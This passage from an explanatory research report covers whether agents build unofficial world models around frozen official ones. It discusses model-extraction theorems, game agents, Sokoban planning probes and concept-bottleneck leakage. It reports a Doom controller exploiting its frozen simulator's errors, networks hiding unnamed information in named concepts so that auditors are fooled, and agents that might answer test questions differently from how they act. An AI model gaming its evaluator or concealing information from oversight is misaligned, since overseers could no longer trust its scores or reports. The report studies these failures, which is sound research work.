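The first was that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes showed that a tester can still recover the probabilities from a randomising agent if δ is below ½. At ½ or above, the agent could toss a coin between the two branches, which always gives it at least half the best chance of success, and the tester would learn nothing about the door from its choices. The error still shrinks as 1/√n, but the bound on it is looser. For the stiff door and 25 pushes, the bound is about 0.13 for a perfect agent and 0.16 when δ is 0.25, compared with 0.06 and 0.07 in the original theorem. Both of the looser bounds are still small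 enough to rule out the frozen model's 0.5.

The second assumption was that the agent sees the full state. Cifuentes proved that the same bound holds even if the agent's observations reveal nothing about where it is. This is possible because the goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually push the door 25 times. Only the first action requires any knowledge, and the agent might achieve the goal without noticing. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

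Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough. The original goals allow the openings to come in any order, so the two branches for 25 pushes cover 33.5 million sequences. Each of Cifuentes's goals offers only two sequences, such as the door opening r times in a row or failing s times in a row. A perfect agent would choose 21 openings in a row (a 10.9% chance) over one failure (10%), but one failure over 22 openings in a row (9.8%). These two choices show that the door's probability of opening is between 0.897 and 0.901. A robot relying on the frozen 0.5 would prefer one failure to even two openings in a row.

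For agents that don't randomise and have δ below ½, the error with these goals shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

### Better numbers or new concepts

In the original theorem, the tester supplies the list of states, so the method gives better probabilities only for transitions between those states. It can detect that a frozen model assigns a probability of 0.5 when the correct value is 0.9, but not that the model's ontology leaves something out altogether.

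The official variables for the alternating door leave out any record of the last trip, so they don't form a controlled Markov process and the original theorem doesn't apply. Adding the door's state on the last trip as a variable would fix this, but the tester would then have supplied the missing concept.

Cifuentes's result on hidden states doesn't remove the difficulty, because the goals still refer to the true states, including those the agent can't see. Whoever writes the goals has to name these states. Cifuentes points out that goals could refer to observations instead. But if every state looked the same, the best policy for such goals would not depend on the transition probabilities, so a tester could not recover them.

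Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closer to showing that an agent needs a new concept. In this version, the tester asks the agent to bet on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Two histories may end with the same observation but call for opposite bets. An agent whose memory treats them alike must bet badly after at least one of them. If the better bet wins with probability at least ½ + γ in each case, the agent's average loss over the two, as a share of the best possible chance of winning, is at least

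2γ / (1 + 2γ)

The delivery robot sees the same thing at the start of every trip, whether the door was open or shut last time. If the door strictly alternates between open and shut, the better bet always wins, so γ is ½ and a robot without memory loses at least half of what it could have won. To do better, the robot must store something that distinguishes the two histories. The bet mentions only the door, an official variable, but winning it requires a distinction that the official model doesn't make. So a goal stated entirely in official variables can require an agent to keep track of something new.

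Whether an agent needs memory depends on the task, however. If the door changes state with probability 0.6, a robot without memory loses at least one-sixth on bets about the door, but a robot that only has to save time still gains nothing by remembering. Nayebi notes more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test.

Storing a distinction is also much weaker than having a readable concept. Nayebi's theorem leaves open what form the memory takes and whether it would still track the same thing in a different building. If the diamond maker had to bet on the results of quantum experiments, it would need to distinguish histories that looked identical in terms of classical atoms, but nothing in its memory might correspond to a proton.

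### What kind of model, and where

Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. In principle, the agent could store a long list of correct choices instead of planning. Its choices would be the same whether the information was spread through a network's weights or concentrated in one part of the network.

Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, asked for a proof of the stronger claim that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world very probably contains a separate world model and a separate search process. Wentworth ruled out theorems that concern only behaviour. A comment under the post describes an agent that would be hard to classify. It starts with a plan and repeatedly draws a few candidate world models. It scores each model against the data and adjusts the plan to do better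 in each one, giving more weight to models with higher scores. According to the comment, its plan should end up the same as that of an agent with a separate model, but a search of its memory would not find a model that represented its overall view of the world.

The commenter did not know whether the most efficient agents would keep modelling and planning separate. Researchers have found signs of planning in some trained networks, but only by looking inside them.

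A model's location in the agent doesn't affect whether it counts as a shadow model, but it matters to designers who want to remove the model or translate the goal into its terms.

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued for a similar-sounding result, the good regulator theorem, which says that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, their proof shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible never acts at random. Such a regulator could take the same action in every state. For example, a heater that is always on would count as a model of a house if constant heating were best. The newer theorem avoids this problem because one fixed response can't be right for every value of k.

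Richens and Everitt had proved a related theorem in 2024. It shows that agents that keep performing well when the environment itself changes must have learned which things cause which. Agents that only have to handle new goals need less causal knowledge. Suppose a door tends to be open when there is a draught. A robot could know exactly how often the two will occur together after each of its actions, and plan perfectly, without knowing whether the draught opens the door or the open door lets in the draught. It would need to know this if somebody started wedging the door shut. So an agent trained to cope with changed surroundings has more reason to build a causal shadow model than an agent trained only on new goals.

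### Looking for a shadow model in an agent's choices

Designers could compare the probabilities implied by an agent's choices with those in the official model. Unlike probing, this wouldn't require access to the agent's activations, and the same procedure would work on very different agents. Richens and colleagues also think the extracted model is useful in itself. Proposals like Dalrymple's need an accurate model of the AI's surroundings, and a capable agent could help supply one. The extracted model should also improve as the agent gets better at long tasks, which is when checks matter most.

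The number of questions is manageable only in small environments. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 possible transitions. Trying 25 values of k for each takes 50,000 questions, or about 10,000 if the tester finds the switching point by halving the range each time. An official model with just 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states and, with 5 actions, more than 5 trillion possible transitions. Testers would have to pick the few transitions that matter most to the official goal.

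Nayebi proposes a less demanding kind of question, in which the agent chooses between betting on an event and entering a lottery with known odds. A plain bet for or against the event can't distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% chance, since the agent should bet the same way in both cases. Varying the lottery's odds reveals the difference. With ten different lotteries and perfect choices, the typical (root mean square) error is at most 0.05. If the agent falls short of the best possible chance of winning by 1% on average, the limit rises to 0.15. This method also works when the agent can't see the full state.

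Both methods depend on the agent being competent, but Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that if a policy is imperfect and looks only at the current state, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it does worse than that rate allows. They therefore suggest certifying an agent one transition at a time. In their experiments, this gave an error limit of 0.67% at depth 100, compared with 5.31% from the original theorem. An agent may model a few important transitions very well and everything else poorly.

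To certify a transition, however, the tester needs to know its true probability or have a good estimate of it, because an incompetent agent can look as if it has learned something. Lu and colleagues proved that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, there is always a false model in which the same behaviour looks good. For example, a robot that took the first branch every time out of habit would seem to believe that doors almost never open. A designer who compared this with the official 0.5 might conclude that the robot had a shadow model, even though it had learned nothing. Counting how often the door really opens would expose the mistake.

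The tester also has to know what the agent is trying to do. The method works out a model from a policy and a goal, so it gives the wrong model if the agent is pursuing a different goal from the one it was given. This is a particular problem for agents like the diamond maker, whose unofficial model changes what the goal refers to. The tester would mistake the change in the goal for a strange belief about diamonds.

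Many agents can't take the test. A delivery robot built to save time, for example, has no way to receive a goal about 25 pushes. Language-model agents are better candidates because they accept almost any goal in words, but they may not answer a hypothetical question with the same predictions they use at work. An agent could pick its first action using the official model, then use a better model when the results count. Testers can reduce this risk by letting the agent carry out some of the test goals. At the stiff door, a robot that relied on the frozen 0.5 would almost always fail when k was 13.

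Finally, testers can ask only about events they have thought of. Questions about single pushes would never uncover the alternating door, but a question about a series of trips could. The official model gives 20 strictly alternating trips far less than a 1% chance. If the robot would rather bet on that pattern than on a lottery with a 1% chance of winning, it is not relying on the official model. The question uses only the official vocabulary, but the tester has to suspect alternation before asking it.

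## Game-playing agents that learn to predict inside their policy

The theorem that general agents contain a world model leaves open when training will produce one. Experiments with game-playing agents help answer this, because researchers have trained policies with a frozen predictor, with a predictor trained only by reward, and with no predictor. Two of these experiments, from 2018 and 2019, used tiny policies and are now mainly of historical interest, but they separate causes that are hard to tell apart in larger systems.

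### A controller that cheated its frozen model

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent from three parts. A vision network compresses each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, uses that list and the agent's action to predict a probability distribution for the next list. A controller chooses the actions. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the vision and recurrent networks on 10,000 games played with random actions, then froze them and trained only the controller.

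The controller was very small by design. For the shooting game Doom, the vision network had about 4.4 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and the prediction network about 1.7 million, but the controller had only 1,088, one for each of the 64 numbers describing the current frame and each of the 1,024 numbers in the prediction network's internal state. The controller had no memory of its own and did not receive the screen image directly.

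In the Doom task, monsters throw fireballs and the agent has to stay alive as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. The prediction network also learned to predict whether the agent was about to die, so it could replace the game during training. The controller trained entirely inside this network, and the controller's score was the number of steps before the network predicted death. Its goal was therefore defined by a variable of the frozen model.

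In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from ever firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller could put it out by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that the controller had access to the prediction network's whole internal state, so it could search for ways to manipulate the network. Such a policy usually works by reaching situations unlike the training data, where the model is wrong.

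To make cheating harder, they raised a setting called the temperature, which makes the model's predictions more random.

| Temperature | Average score inside the frozen model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game, and an average above 750 counts as solving it. Scores varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 556 steps at the best temperature. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the controller did, so it didn't need to find a trick. Its near-perfect score in the model came from this error, and the policy it learned was no better than random play in the real game.

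The controller had no reason to correct the model, because learning how real fireballs behave would not have raised its score in a simulation where it could put them out. The delivery robot would be in the same position if it trained only in a simulation built from its frozen model. Ha and Schmidhuber noted that a controller could in principle learn to ignore a flawed model, as Schmidhuber had suggested in 2015, but theirs depended on the model for all its training. Raising the temperature made the model's errors too unreliable to exploit but did not remove them, and finding the best temperature required scores from the real game.

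*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that performs better in reality. The delivery robot's frozen model is exploitable in this sense because it ranks the constant detour above the rule that uses memory, even though the rule is faster on real trips. Such a reversed ranking leads to exploitation when policies are scored by the model, but when they are scored by real results, it rewards a policy for predicting better than the model does.

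The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies. The exceptions are models that rank all the policies exactly as reality does, and cases where every policy is equally good in the model or in reality. The proof doesn't show that training will find a reversal, and it may not cover a controller with 1,088 weights, which can carry out only a small fraction of the possible policies. The Doom controller found an exploit anyway, so using a small controller gives little protection against this failure.

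### How newer systems limit exploitation

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising behaviour in trained systems, groups the Doom case with agents that exploit bugs in hand-written simulators. In one such simulator, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to ride on boxes to get over walls. Designers can usually patch such bugs, but they can't patch an official model without unfreezing it.

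In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded play. In the last stage of training, they froze the world model, the large network that makes the predictions, and trained only two small parts attached to it, a policy that chooses actions and a part that estimates future reward. A penalty kept the policy close to a frozen copy of itself that had learned to imitate the recorded players, which should also keep the agent away from strange situations where the model is wrong. Training the whole network brought only small extra benefits.

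Other researchers keep updating the model. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that a changed policy visits, so the robotics system World-VLA-Loop feeds the latest policy's attempts back into its simulator. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar system, WoVR, in which the model and the policy develop together. *RENEW* (2026) aims to repair exploited models by learning from preferences. These remedies are reasonable for robotics, but they all change the official model, which designers who had written a goal in its variables were trying to avoid.

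### Speed, memory and an untrained predictor

Ha and Schmidhuber also trained a controller on real scores in a car-racing game. It had 867 parameters and scored 906 on average. Without input from the prediction network, it received only the current compressed frame, and its score fell to 632. Adding a layer of 40 units to this restricted controller gave it 1,443 parameters, more than the original, but raised the score only to 788.

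Memory seems to explain most of the remaining gap. A single frame doesn't show the car's speed, so a controller of any size that sees one frame at a time can't work it out. The prediction network's internal state retains some information from earlier frames.

Tallec and colleagues tested this in a blog post, also titled *world models*. They repeated the car-racing experiment but left the prediction network at its random starting weights, so its predictions were useless. The agent scored 870, compared with 860 with a trained network, a negligible difference because scores varied by about 120. They concluded that even a random recurrent network holds some useful information about recent frames, and that this was enough for the controller.

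This is a case of leakage. Nobody had trained the random network's numbers to represent speed or anything else, but a linear controller learned from real scores to use them. An auditor who judged the network only by its predictions would have thought it useless. The result also weakens the claim that the original agent drove well because it had learned to predict.

### A predictor that nobody trained to predict

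Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, asked whether reward alone could teach an agent to predict. At each step, their agent saw the real game with only a small probability (the "peek probability"). Otherwise, a second network generated a substitute observation from the previous observation and action. The policy's input didn't indicate whether an observation was real or a substitute. Training adjusted both networks to raise the score in the real game, and never compared a substitute with the real observation it replaced.

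In the main task, the agent pushes a cart back and forth to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it there. If the substitutes are nonsense, the policy pushes at the wrong moments and scores badly. Any change that makes them a better guide to the pole's movement tends to raise the score, so training keeps it. With a peek probability of 10%, or an average of nine unseen frames for each one seen, the agent still solved the task. At 5%, it succeeded about half the time.

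To find out what the second network had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained a new policy entirely inside it and then moved that policy to the real game. Some of these policies could swing the real pole up and balance it briefly. The second networks that worked best for this came from agents with peek probabilities of about 3% to 5%. Agents that saw most frames never developed a useful predictor, because they didn't need one.

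The predictors were accurate only where accuracy helped the agent. One placed the pole's balancing point at a slight tilt, which did little harm because an occasional real observation was enough to keep the pole up. In another game, the agent moved around a grid collecting apples and avoiding fires, and a typical predictor reliably predicted the results of moving down or right, but not up or left. So even a useful unofficial world model may be accurate only in parts, and testers who checked only the inaccurate parts could miss it.

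A model can also be badly wrong without any pressure to replace it. Freeman and colleagues showed that in the easier task of balancing a pole that starts upright, a controller designed for a pole with random physics will often balance the real one.

The grid game is the closest match to the lamp trick. The substitute observations had 50 yes-or-no entries, each meant to show whether a certain square held an apple or a fire. Researchers could recognise the second network's predictions when its structure was suited to grids, but not when it was a general-purpose network, even though the agent then scored almost as well. The most likely explanation is that the entries had become a private code between the two networks, while keeping their official names.

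Freeman and colleagues expected that a large policy might do this, so they usually kept their policies small. The cart-and-pole policy had only about 70 parameters, which limited how elaborate a code it could decode and made the second network easier to interpret. But a small policy can still use a simple shadow model. For example, handling the alternating door takes only one stored bit and a choice between two routes.

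### Plans inside a Sokoban player

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with no official predictor. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board and has three recurrent layers, each of which runs three times before every move. It learned from reward over 250 million moves.

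Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might keep two facts about each square: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". They trained linear probes to read these facts from the activations at the square's own position. The probes did far better than similar probes that were given only the board, so the agent had already done most of the computation needed to predict its route.

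The decoded routes looked like plans. They grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five moves before acting, its plans became more accurate during the wait. These plans appeared in training at about the same time as the agent began to solve additional levels when given time to think.

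A probe can find information that an agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activations. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and a pattern pointing along the long one. The agent took the long route and still solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Random patterns of similar size worked in 28% to 34% of cases. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

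A plan such as "I will push this box left" is partly a fact about the agent's own intentions, so a plan alone is not a world model. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the missing part in a similar Sokoban agent. They found that certain groups of activations store the planned moves, and that the weights connecting these groups encode how each move changes a position. Other weights produce negative values at walls and other obstacles, which cut off routes that can't work. The researchers describe this as part of a learned transition model, a model of how actions change the state. The weights hold the general rules of the game, while the activations hold what applies to the current puzzle.

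When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored values in the 59 planning groups at each step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the values in the other 37 groups lowered it by 10.5%. When they multiplied the connecting weights by 1.4, an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 one. The main findings held in four other networks trained from different starting points.

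Planning is easy to find in Sokoban agents because their activations have the same grid layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a second game and in a different type of network, but say it is unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) extends the search to a robot-control network with no explicit world model. Probes could read changes in the robot's surroundings from the network's activations, and more pretraining compute improved the results, but such probes may find only correlations.

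### A frozen predictor with a larger policy

None of these agents combined a frozen official model with a large policy that could learn to work around it. An older design, the Imagination-Augmented Agent, came closer. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Weber, Racanière and colleagues trained a predictor for Sokoban and froze it. For each possible move, the predictor generated the next few frames, and a trainable network summarized them. The policy used these summaries and the real image of the board, and learned from scores in the real game.

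The agent solved 85% of levels when it imagined five steps, while an ordinary agent solved less than 60% and an enlarged one 70%. Weber and colleagues then replaced the predictor with a much worse one, whose predictions made boxes and other objects vanish or appear twice. The agent did about as well as before, but a planner that only added up the predicted rewards did far worse with the same predictor.

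A policy trained on real scores can learn how much to rely on a frozen world model. Weber and colleagues suggest that their policy used the early imagined frames and ignored the later ones, where errors had built up. The policy could also have learned some of the rules of Sokoban from the raw images. The researchers didn't look inside it for such knowledge, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

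| Agent | Official predictor | Policy | Memory outside the predictor | Raw input | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom | Frozen | 1,088 parameters | None | None | The frozen model |
| Car racing (2018) | Frozen | 867 parameters | None | None | The real game |
| Cart and pole | None, but reward shapes a second network | About 70 parameters | None | Occasional | The real game |
| Sokoban (2025) | None | Three recurrent layers | Yes | Full | The real game |
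| Sokoban (2017) | Frozen | Large network | None between moves | Full | The real game |

The setup of the Doom and car-racing agents resembles the strictest way of freezing a robot's model, in which the policy receives only official variables. But their official variables included the predictor's memory, so the restriction was much looser than it looks. The cart-and-pole agent also had to work from a fixed list of variables, but reward could change how the second network filled them in. The 2017 Sokoban agent fits the permissive design because it had a frozen model and also received raw input. The 2025 agent received raw input too but had no official model. None of these agents had only its valuation frozen.

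Where the agents' scores came from seems to have mattered most. The Doom controller was scored by its world model and exploited that model's errors, while the agents scored in real games learned to use whatever helped them there. But the agents also differed in size, memory, input and task, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

### An experiment that would test the whole arrangement

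A direct test could use a Sokoban-like game with two routes to the targets, one through a gate that the agent can't see when it has to choose. The frozen predictor would give the gate a ½ chance of being open on each level, but the real gate would alternate between open and closed from one level to the next. In some versions, a mark on the wall would show whether the gate was about to open, but the official variables would not include the mark. The agent's goal would be to get the boxes onto the targets in as few moves as possible, as counted by the frozen model's variables.

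Researchers would then vary four things independently: whether the policy is a large network or a linear controller, whether it has memory that lasts between levels, whether it sees the raw image, and whether its score comes from the real game or the frozen model. Each of the 16 combinations would need several training runs. A second set of runs with a truly random gate would show what the same agents do when the official model is right.

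For each combination, researchers could calculate the best average score that a policy could achieve if it treated the gate as random. An agent that beat this score in the real game would have to be using information that the official model lacks. Researchers could then probe the agent's activations for the gate's next state. Finding it wouldn't show that the agent uses it, since even an untrained recurrent network may keep a trace of the last level. They would also have to reverse the stored value and see whether the agent then chose the wrong route.

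The Sokoban results suggest that a large policy with memory and real scores would beat the limit. If a linear controller also beat it, keeping the policy small would be a poor safeguard. If the large policy stayed at the limit even with raw images, long memory and plenty of training, that would be the best evidence so far that an agent can be given a frozen model without building another model around it.

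## Networks that must reason through fixed, named concepts

In most of these game-playing agents, the official variables got their meaning from training, so researchers couldn't easily check whether a variable matched its name. They can check this in some image classifiers, because people choose a list of named concepts before training and the classifier can reach an answer only through those concepts. These classifiers have an official vocabulary but no official world model, since they don't predict how the world changes. They are still the closest thing to a frozen vocabulary that researchers have tested under controlled conditions.

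### From picture to concepts to answer

In a concept bottleneck model, one network takes a picture and gives a value to each concept on a fixed list. Another network receives only those values and gives the answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used this design to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. They also used it to identify 200 bird species from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. The training pictures came with concept values as well as the right answers.

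The design lets people correct the model. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can change that one value, and the grade will change to match. This works only if the value represents the concept it is named after. A goal written in terms of that value would depend on the same condition.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two networks with an ordinary network that had no concept list.

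| Training, bird task | Wrong species | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: the answer network learns from the true concept values | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential: the concept network learns first, then the answer network learns from its outputs | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint: both networks learn together | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, with probes to read the attributes | 17.5% | 9.3% |

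Joint training recovered most of the accuracy lost by using the concept list. Koh and colleagues point out that joint training lets the model modify the concepts to suit the task. The attribute errors, which were the lowest of all, did not reveal any such modification. On the X-rays, all three versions were about as accurate as the ordinary network.

### How a value of 0.73 can carry a message

The concept network usually reports a graded number rather than yes or no. A bone-spur value of 0.73 should mean that a bone spur is probably there. But if the concept network tends to report 0.73 for one kind of picture and 0.78 for another, the answer network can learn to tell the two kinds apart even though both values mean "probably yes", an effect called leakage.

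Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a network's concept outputs can carry information beyond the named concepts, even in a very simple setup. They used pictures of handwritten digits, with every four and five removed and equal numbers of odd and even digits. The only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", so the correct value of both was always no, and someone who knew those values could only guess whether a digit was odd or even. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept network first, froze it, and then trained a second network to predict odd or even from its two outputs. The second network was right 69% of the time.

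It could do this because a graded output depends on how far a picture is from the concept network's boundary for "four". A nine presumably looks more like a four than a zero does, so the two get different values even if both are close to "no". The "four" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction along which the digit pictures varied, and position along that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

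The concept network was never trained to help with this task, and it was frozen before the second network began to learn. Freezing the part that fills in the official variables therefore doesn't prevent leakage. The car-racing controller made similar use of a recurrent network with random weights.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues left a concept off the list. Each case had three independent coordinates, and the answer was yes if at least two of them were positive. The list contained only "the first is positive" and "the second is positive". When these agree, they determine the answer; otherwise it depends on the third coordinate, which is equally likely to be positive or not. A network given only the two listed facts can therefore be right at most 75% of the time, and a network trained on their true values reached that limit. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the limit at about 83%,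 which seems to be a mistake.) With joint training, the bottleneck model was right more than 90% of the time.

The two named outputs also encoded information about the missing concept. The first output ranked a case with a positive first coordinate above one with a negative first coordinate 97% of the time, and the second did equally well for its own coordinate, so both would have satisfied an auditor. But each output also ranked cases correctly by the third coordinate about 75% of the time, whereas an output with no information about that coordinate would have scored 50%.

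Designers of a frozen ontology should expect this situation, in which the list of concepts omits something that affects the score. Adding a spare, unnamed output didn't solve the problem. The spare output didn't consistently learn the missing concept across training runs, and the named outputs still leaked information about it. Concept whitening, which removes correlations between outputs, also failed, because uncorrelated outputs can still share information.

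Leakage would also get around the strictest way of freezing the delivery robot's model, in which the policy receives only official variables. Suppose a learned network computes those variables from camera images, and one of them represents whether the robot's lamp is on. If the network outputs 0.99 when the caretaker's trolley is near the starting point and 0.97 when it isn't, both values mean "on", but the policy can use the difference to predict whether the door is about to open.

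### What yes-or-no values prevent

The obvious remedy is to round every value to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* tested this on data in which the concepts had nothing to do with the answer. With graded values, the model still scored well, so the accuracy must have come from leakage. With *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022)

 as a guide, designers might think that rounding is enough, because it brought accuracy down to about 50%, the level of guessing. Averaging several graded outputs for the same picture did not have this effect, and some leakage remained.

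A concept value rounded to 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, but a list of them can carry many. Ten yes-or-no concepts, for example, have 1,024 possible patterns. Identifying one species out of 200 takes less than eight bits, and Koh and colleagues' 112 bird attributes have room for far more than that.

Mahinpei and colleagues measured how much information gets through the concepts. They used pictures of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and made meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of possible pictures. Each concept records only which side of its boundary a picture is on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones.

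| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with graded values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that sees all 784 pixels scores 99%. Rounding clearly helps, and beyond 50 concepts the rounded values add almost nothing, but 78% is still far above guessing for concepts that mean nothing. The yes-or-no result doesn't strictly require leakage, since each value can correctly show which side of its boundary an input falls on, and the information comes from the combination of values. Likewise, a long list of official variables might together determine a quantity that nobody named, even if every variable is accurate.

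Even with rounding, if both networks learn together, the concept network can also learn to output a wrong yes in just those cases where that helps the answer network. The two networks in the 2019 apple-and-fire game seem to have developed a private code even though the entries could only be yes or no.

Independent training with yes-or-no values prevents this, because the answer network learns only from the true concept values and so can't learn a code. But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that performance suffers because the two networks can't adapt to each other. The restriction would be severe for an agent. The delivery robot's policy would have to learn from somebody's accurate record of the official variables instead of from its own camera.

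Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to recover the lost performance. They blame leakage partly on concept lists that are too short, so their model adds a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no values that can hold information missing from the list. The model also predicts the named concepts one after another, taking the earlier values into account, which matters when concepts tend to occur together. For example, a blurred X-ray might leave a 50% chance that two signs of disease are both present and a 50% chance that neither is. A model that predicted each sign separately would miss that link between them.

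The side channel keeps the unofficial information but gives it a known place to go, which should leave less of it in the named values. But the named values then no longer account for the whole answer. As Koh and colleagues observed of earlier designs, a second path from picture to answer makes it impossible to change one concept and see its effect in isolation.

### Measuring leakage

A model can leak without losing any accuracy, so the leak has to be measured directly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two published measures. Concept-task leakage compares how much a reported value reveals about the answer with how much the true value would. If c is the true value of a concept, ĉ the reported one and Y the answer, it is, in its simplest form,

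I(ĉ; Y) − I(c; Y)

averaged over the concepts, where I(X; Y) is the number of bits that X reveals about Y. Interconcept leakage makes the same comparison for what two concepts reveal about each other.

In single training runs, an ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for concept-task leakage, and a model that represents each concept by a list of numbers scored 0.098. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a model that predicts the answer from the picture rather than from its concepts. Its concepts leaked little because the answer didn't depend on them. A low leakage score on an agent's official variables could likewise mean that the policy gets its information elsewhere.

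These measures would also miss the delivery robot's original lamp trick, because the lamp really is on. Its true value reveals the state of the door just as the reported value does, so the difference is zero.

They can also miss codes that involve more than one concept. Suppose two yes-or-no concepts have nothing to do with a yes-or-no answer, and yes and no are equally common for all three. The concept network could report the first concept correctly, then make the second match it when the answer is yes and differ from it when the answer is no. Neither reported value alone predicts the answer or the other value, so both measures are zero, but comparing the two values gives the answer every time. A check against labelled examples would expose this crude code, because the second concept would be right only half the time.

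*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests groups of concepts together. It trains one linear classifier on the true values and another on the reported values, and counts any advantage of the second as leakage. In one example, a model that had to identify men in photographs encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". But a linear classifier can't test whether two yes-or-no values match, so this measure would miss the two-concept code too.

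Some researchers don't want to eliminate leakage, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) suggests. Mahinpei and colleagues give one reason to tolerate it during development. If graded values predict the answer much better than yes-or-no values, the concept list is probably missing something, and an expert can look for what to add. Designers could use the same comparison to test an official ontology before freezing it.

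### Fixed rules and the wrong meanings

Neuro-symbolic systems replace the answer network with logical rules written by people. A network still identifies the concepts in a picture, but training can't change how the rules turn those concepts into an answer. Labelling every concept in every picture is expensive, so these systems are usually trained with labels for only the final answers.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies a failure called a reasoning shortcut, in which a network gives the concepts unintended meanings that still satisfy the fixed rules and produce correct answers. The pupil who thought that "motherland" meant China was using such a shortcut, which gave correct answers until the lesson about the Soviet dog.

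The smallest example uses two bits and their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a network reads the bits from a picture, a fixed rule computes the exclusive-or, and training checks only the result. The network might read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| Real bits | Correct answer | Bits as the network reads them | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
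| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The network gets every answer right while misreading every bit. The table covers all possible cases, so more training data can't help. Suppose an agent uses this network to see, and its designers give it the goal of switching the first bit on. The goal is satisfied when the first variable reads 1, which happens when the real bit is 0, so the agent would switch the bit off.

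The leakage measures don't detect the reversal. A reversed bit carries exactly as much information about everything else as the correct one, so the differences are all zero. A labelled example of a single bit exposes the reversal.

That one example is enough only if the same network reads each bit separately. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) count the possible readings in their review, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. When the bits are read separately, the reversal is the only wrong reading that gives perfect answers. A network that reads both bits at once can take each of the four pictures for either of the two pairs with the right exclusive-or, which makes 2⁴ = 16 readings, 15 of them wrong. Labeling one picture would leave 8 readings, and all four would need labels to leave only the correct one.

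With three bits and a rule that checks whether the number of ones is odd, the same count gives 4⁸ = 65,536 readings. In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system on this task until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each. Every model had learned a shortcut. When they forced the systems to process each bit separately, no model learned one, but this depends on the number of bits being odd. Reversing all three bits changes whether the number of ones is odd, so a model that reversed them would give wrong answers. With an even number of bits, a model could reverse every bit and still answer correctly.

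### Pedestrians and red lights

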